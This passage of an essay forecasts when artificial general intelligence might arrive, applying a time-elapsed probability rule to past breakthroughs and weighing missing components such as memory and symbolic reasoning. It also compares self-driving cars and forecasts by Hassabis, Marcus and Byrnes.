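To see why, suppose nine years have passed. If that is a quarter of the wait, the whole wait is 36 years and 27 remain. More than 27 years remain only if f, the fraction of the wait that has passed, is less than a quarter, and the chance of that is 25 percent. The formula gives the same result, 9/36.

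| Chance that the breakthrough has happened | Transformer, s = 9 | Deep learning, s = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50 percent | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75 percent | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90 percent | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander gives a breakthrough a 25 percent chance of arriving within three to five years, and points out that this is about as long as people who believe in language models alone expect to wait for general AI. His median of nine or sixteen years is the fairer figure to compare with their expected wait. The same rule leaves a 25 percent chance that the next breakthrough comparable to the transformer will take more than 27 years, so it supports taking early dates seriously without ruling out late ones.

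### Choosing where to start the clock

The rule gives very different answers depending on which discovery starts the clock. All the dates below are from Alexander's list.

| Starting point | Years so far | Chance of a breakthrough within 5 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 71 percent | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 56 percent | 4 years |
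| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 36 percent | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 24 percent | 16 years |
| Multilayer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 8 percent | 59 years |

Anyone can make the estimated wait short or long by choosing how revolutionary the next discovery has to be. The list of discoveries was also made in hindsight, after researchers knew which ones had mattered.

The clock can also start when researchers first identified the problem, because a new discovery as important as the transformer would not help if it solved some other problem. Marcus published his digit-copying experiment in 1998, so by this measure the problem of learning general rules has been open for 28 years. The rule then gives a 15 percent chance of a solution within five years and a median wait of 28 years. This starting point suits people who think general AI needs one particular ability, as most supporters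 of the neurosymbolic critique do. It is too pessimistic if networks have already solved part of the problem, as the symbol-like mechanisms inside them suggest.

The rule also leaves out everything researchers know about their field. Alexander argues that even if later discoveries are harder to make, the pace stays roughly constant because fields usually gain researchers as they age. He adds that AI has gained them unusually fast and will soon have AI systems doing research as well, so he regards his figures as an upper bound on the wait. But those researchers shorten the wait only if they are looking for the missing component, and he expects large laboratories to avoid risky new paradigms for as long as scaling works.

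### What happens if scaling stalls

Alexander predicts that if scaling stops working, there will be "a few months of confusion", and then laboratories will try the many proposals they already have until one succeeds and progress continues from where it left off. So he thinks the best forecast may be to extend the current trend, even if language models never reach general AI.

This prediction conflicts with the assumption that the component and the rest of the system are developed in parallel. If laboratories start looking for the component only when everything else is ready, the delay is H + I instead of max(0, H − S) + I. With I at one year, a six-month search adds a year and a half, but a nine-year search, the median from his own rule, adds ten years. His prediction therefore depends on a good enough proposal already being available.

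AlphaGo gives some support for this, since its search method was available years before suitable networks appeared. Laboratories could try two existing proposals, DreamCoder and DeepProbLog, in the same way, but both have worked only on small problems.

Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would need little time to mature. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and he says laboratories spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computers, so they could train a very large version of a new system almost at once. This would save years if the new method mainly needed computing power. But he also lists two later discoveries that transformers needed, training on human feedback and step-by-step reasoning. More computers would have made these ideas easier to test, but someone still had to think of them. A new paradigm may need similar additions before it is useful, and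 the delay would then be longer than the time needed to train one large system.

### How many parts are missing

These calculations assume that general AI needs only one breakthrough. If it needs several, the chance of having them all soon is much smaller. The table below applies the rule with s = 9. "Side by side" means researchers look for all the parts at once, and finding one doesn't help them find another. "One after the other" means the second search begins when the first ends, and each wait has the same probabilities.

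| Breakthroughs still to come | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36 percent | 53 percent | 69 percent |
| Two, side by side | 13 percent | 28 percent | 48 percent |
| Two, one after the other | 8 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| Four, side by side | 2 percent | 8 percent | 23 percent |

The median wait rises from 9 years for one breakthrough to 22 for two and 48 for four, even when researchers work on all of them at once. Each additional breakthrough needed raises the chance that at least one will take a very long time.

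Marcus's 2020 programme called for a hybrid architecture, large-scale knowledge, reasoning, and cognitive models (internal models of the world). He now says that only the first has happened. If the other three required independent breakthroughs, the median wait under the rule would be about 35 years, but they are hardly independent. In his description, a system takes in information, uses its knowledge to build a model of the situation, and reasons over that model to reach a decision. Progress on any one of the three would probably help with the others.

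Marcus also mentions an early system, SHRDLU, that already combined two of them. The program, which Terry Winograd described in 1971, kept an internal model of stacked blocks and reasoned over it to work out what would change. The missing part is therefore a version that works outside a toy world. We could count this as one breakthrough or three, and counting it as three instead of one lowers the estimated chance of success within ten years from 53 percent to 15 percent.

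*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-signed, gives a longer list. It defines general AI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, tests AI systems with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests, and scores each ability out of ten.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
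|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 did best at language and mathematics. It scored 7 for reasoning, which covers deduction, induction and planning, the abilities closest to symbol manipulation. It did worst at storing long-term memories, such as the name of a person it met the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They suggest that it might be solved by a module that keeps adjusting the network's weights, which would be neural rather than symbolic.

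If memory takes eight years to develop and the symbolic component takes five, and work on both proceeds in parallel, the symbolic component adds only the time needed to integrate it. General AI may still be far off, but memory would be the reason. The scores are for models from 2025, so they don't show which gaps remain.

The total score alone is a poor basis for a forecast. GPT-5 came about two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that rate, the total would reach 100 around 2029. But both models scored zero on storing memories, so extrapolating from those two scores can't show when that ability will arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts.

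*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies this idea by combining the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them so that a strength can't make up for a serious weakness. In working memory, GPT-5 scored 100 percent with text, 0 with sound, 25 with images and 50 when it had to combine them. The ordinary average is about 44 percent, but the geometric mean is 1.9 percent. A single zero would make the geometric mean exactly zero, so the calculation must replace zeros with a small positive number. The geometric mean is closer than the ordinary average to the delay formula, in which general AI can't arrive until its slowest part is ready.

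Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about workarounds that make a system look more general than it is. Engineers give a model a very long text to read because it can't remember earlier work, or connect it to a search engine because it can't recall facts reliably. These workarounds are quick to add, which supports the second premise, but they may leave the original weakness in place, which counts against the third. Hendrycks and colleagues add that mistaking workarounds for real abilities can lead people to misjudge when general AI will arrive.

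### Byrnes on a single missing discovery

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues that language models lack a fairly simple learning method that the human brain uses and nobody has worked out. He thinks discovering it could supply nearly everything they are missing. He expects that language models will never be able to found and run a large company by themselves, whatever is added to them, though he doesn't defend this belief in the essay.

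His evidence is that the brain's design has to fit into a small genome and changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet that design, unmodified, let people invent farming, science and computers. One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. He replies that some simple inventions, such as wheels on suitcases, arrived surprisingly late.

Byrnes says nobody knows when the discovery will come, but he usually guesses "probably 5 to 25 years". In support of the early end, he notes that only five years separated the first modern language models, in 2018, from GPT-4. He expects the new method to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in essentially every field, at most two years after it first seems relevant to general AI. He thinks this last stage might take no more than 30 person-years of research.

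If he is right, S hardly matters, because the new system would learn from scratch and would not need most of what laboratories are building now. Superintelligence would arrive 5 to 27 years after he wrote, which is between one year earlier and 21 years later than a forecast of six years from the same date. Believing that language models are the wrong approach therefore doesn't commit him to a late date.

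A commenter on the essay doubts that the last stage would be so quick, because researchers would probably first build a weaker version of the new method and combine it with language models, which would spread its effects over a longer period. The commenter adds that the core of today's language models is also simple enough to explain in about 30 pages, yet developing them took years. Chess and Go programs also took many years to improve from the level of ordinary players to that of the best. These examples are a good reason not to set I close to zero just because the central idea is simple.

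Byrnes's view also lends little support to the argument for a short delay, because the component he thinks is missing is an undiscovered learning method rather than existing symbolic software.

### The slow case of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are hybrids that took much longer than AlphaGo. They combine neural networks, which recognise other cars and pedestrians, with maps, search and hand-written rules. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a desert course in a competition run by the American military. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. Its successor, Waymo, first opened rides without a human driver to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, 11 years after the project began, and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, after 15 years.

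Someone who watched the 2005 race might have concluded that the parts existed and needed only a year or two of integration. Such forecasts continued for a long time. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) criticises the press for repeating Musk's overoptimistic claims about driverless cars for a decade.

Cars may be an unusually slow case, because a mistake can kill someone and companies have to test them on real roads. An AI that does office work can make some mistakes and still match the people it replaces, and a laboratory can run thousands of tests at once. But the example shows that a hybrid can work in a demonstration many years before it works reliably in an open environment. AlphaGo and AlphaProof were developed quickly in fields with fixed rules, so their development times are a poor guide to I for a general system.

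### Forecasts by people who think more than scaling is necessary

People who think general AI needs something beyond scaling don't all expect a long wait for it. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in April Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, named continual learning, memory and more consistent reasoning as problems that researchers still have to solve. By October, he expected general AI within two to three years.

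| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | December 2025 | 5 to 10 years |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | 5 to 10 years |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | About 2030, give or take a year |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | 2 to 3 years |
| Marcus | June 2026 | Not this decade |
| Byrnes | 2025 | Probably 5 to 25 years |

In January, Hassabis defined general AI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, including the creativity to devise a theory like Einstein's or a new kind of art like Picasso's, along with physical skills. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, says he shares this definition and sides with Hassabis's January forecast over his June one. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that in October Hassabis still meant the full cognitive range of the human brain. A looser definition therefore doesn't seem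 to explain why Hassabis's forecast changed.

Marcus's statement rules out general AI before 2030 but is compatible with a date early in the next decade. The forecast he endorsed runs from 2031 to 2036. In the onstage interview, he estimated that the remaining breakthroughs will take at least a decade, which suggests 2036 or later. Marcus is the best-known supporter of the neurosymbolic critique, and he has not said that general AI is many decades away.

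Marcus has also endorsed an easier definition, in *A Definition of AGI*. It requires the abilities of a well-educated adult and leaves out physical skills, so a system could meet it without being able to do the work of an Einstein. A forecast for one definition can't be used as a forecast for the other. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, gives a third definition, which requires flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. The essay cites a similar emphasis on open-ended learning in a 2014 account by Ben Goertzel, a long-time researcher in general AI, and criticizes others for weakening the term since then.

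Statements collected by R&D World show the effect of weaker definitions. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that general AI already exists, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said his company was 70 to 80 percent of the way there and expected to finish within a couple of years. He meant AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, and he expected its performance to remain uneven.

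LeCun's and Chollet's views are harder to compare with these. In Alexander's account, LeCun thinks the first general AI may use deep learning but won't be a language model, which is a claim about its design rather than its date. Chollet's five to ten years is a guess about time already lost, so it isn't an estimate of how much remains.

None of these forecasts is strong evidence about the length of the delay. Hassabis leads work on the technology, and Tom's Guide reports that he acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject more seriously. The midpoint of his forecast also moved from about 2033 to about 2029 in ten months, a change four times as large as the one-year delay that a quickly built component would add.
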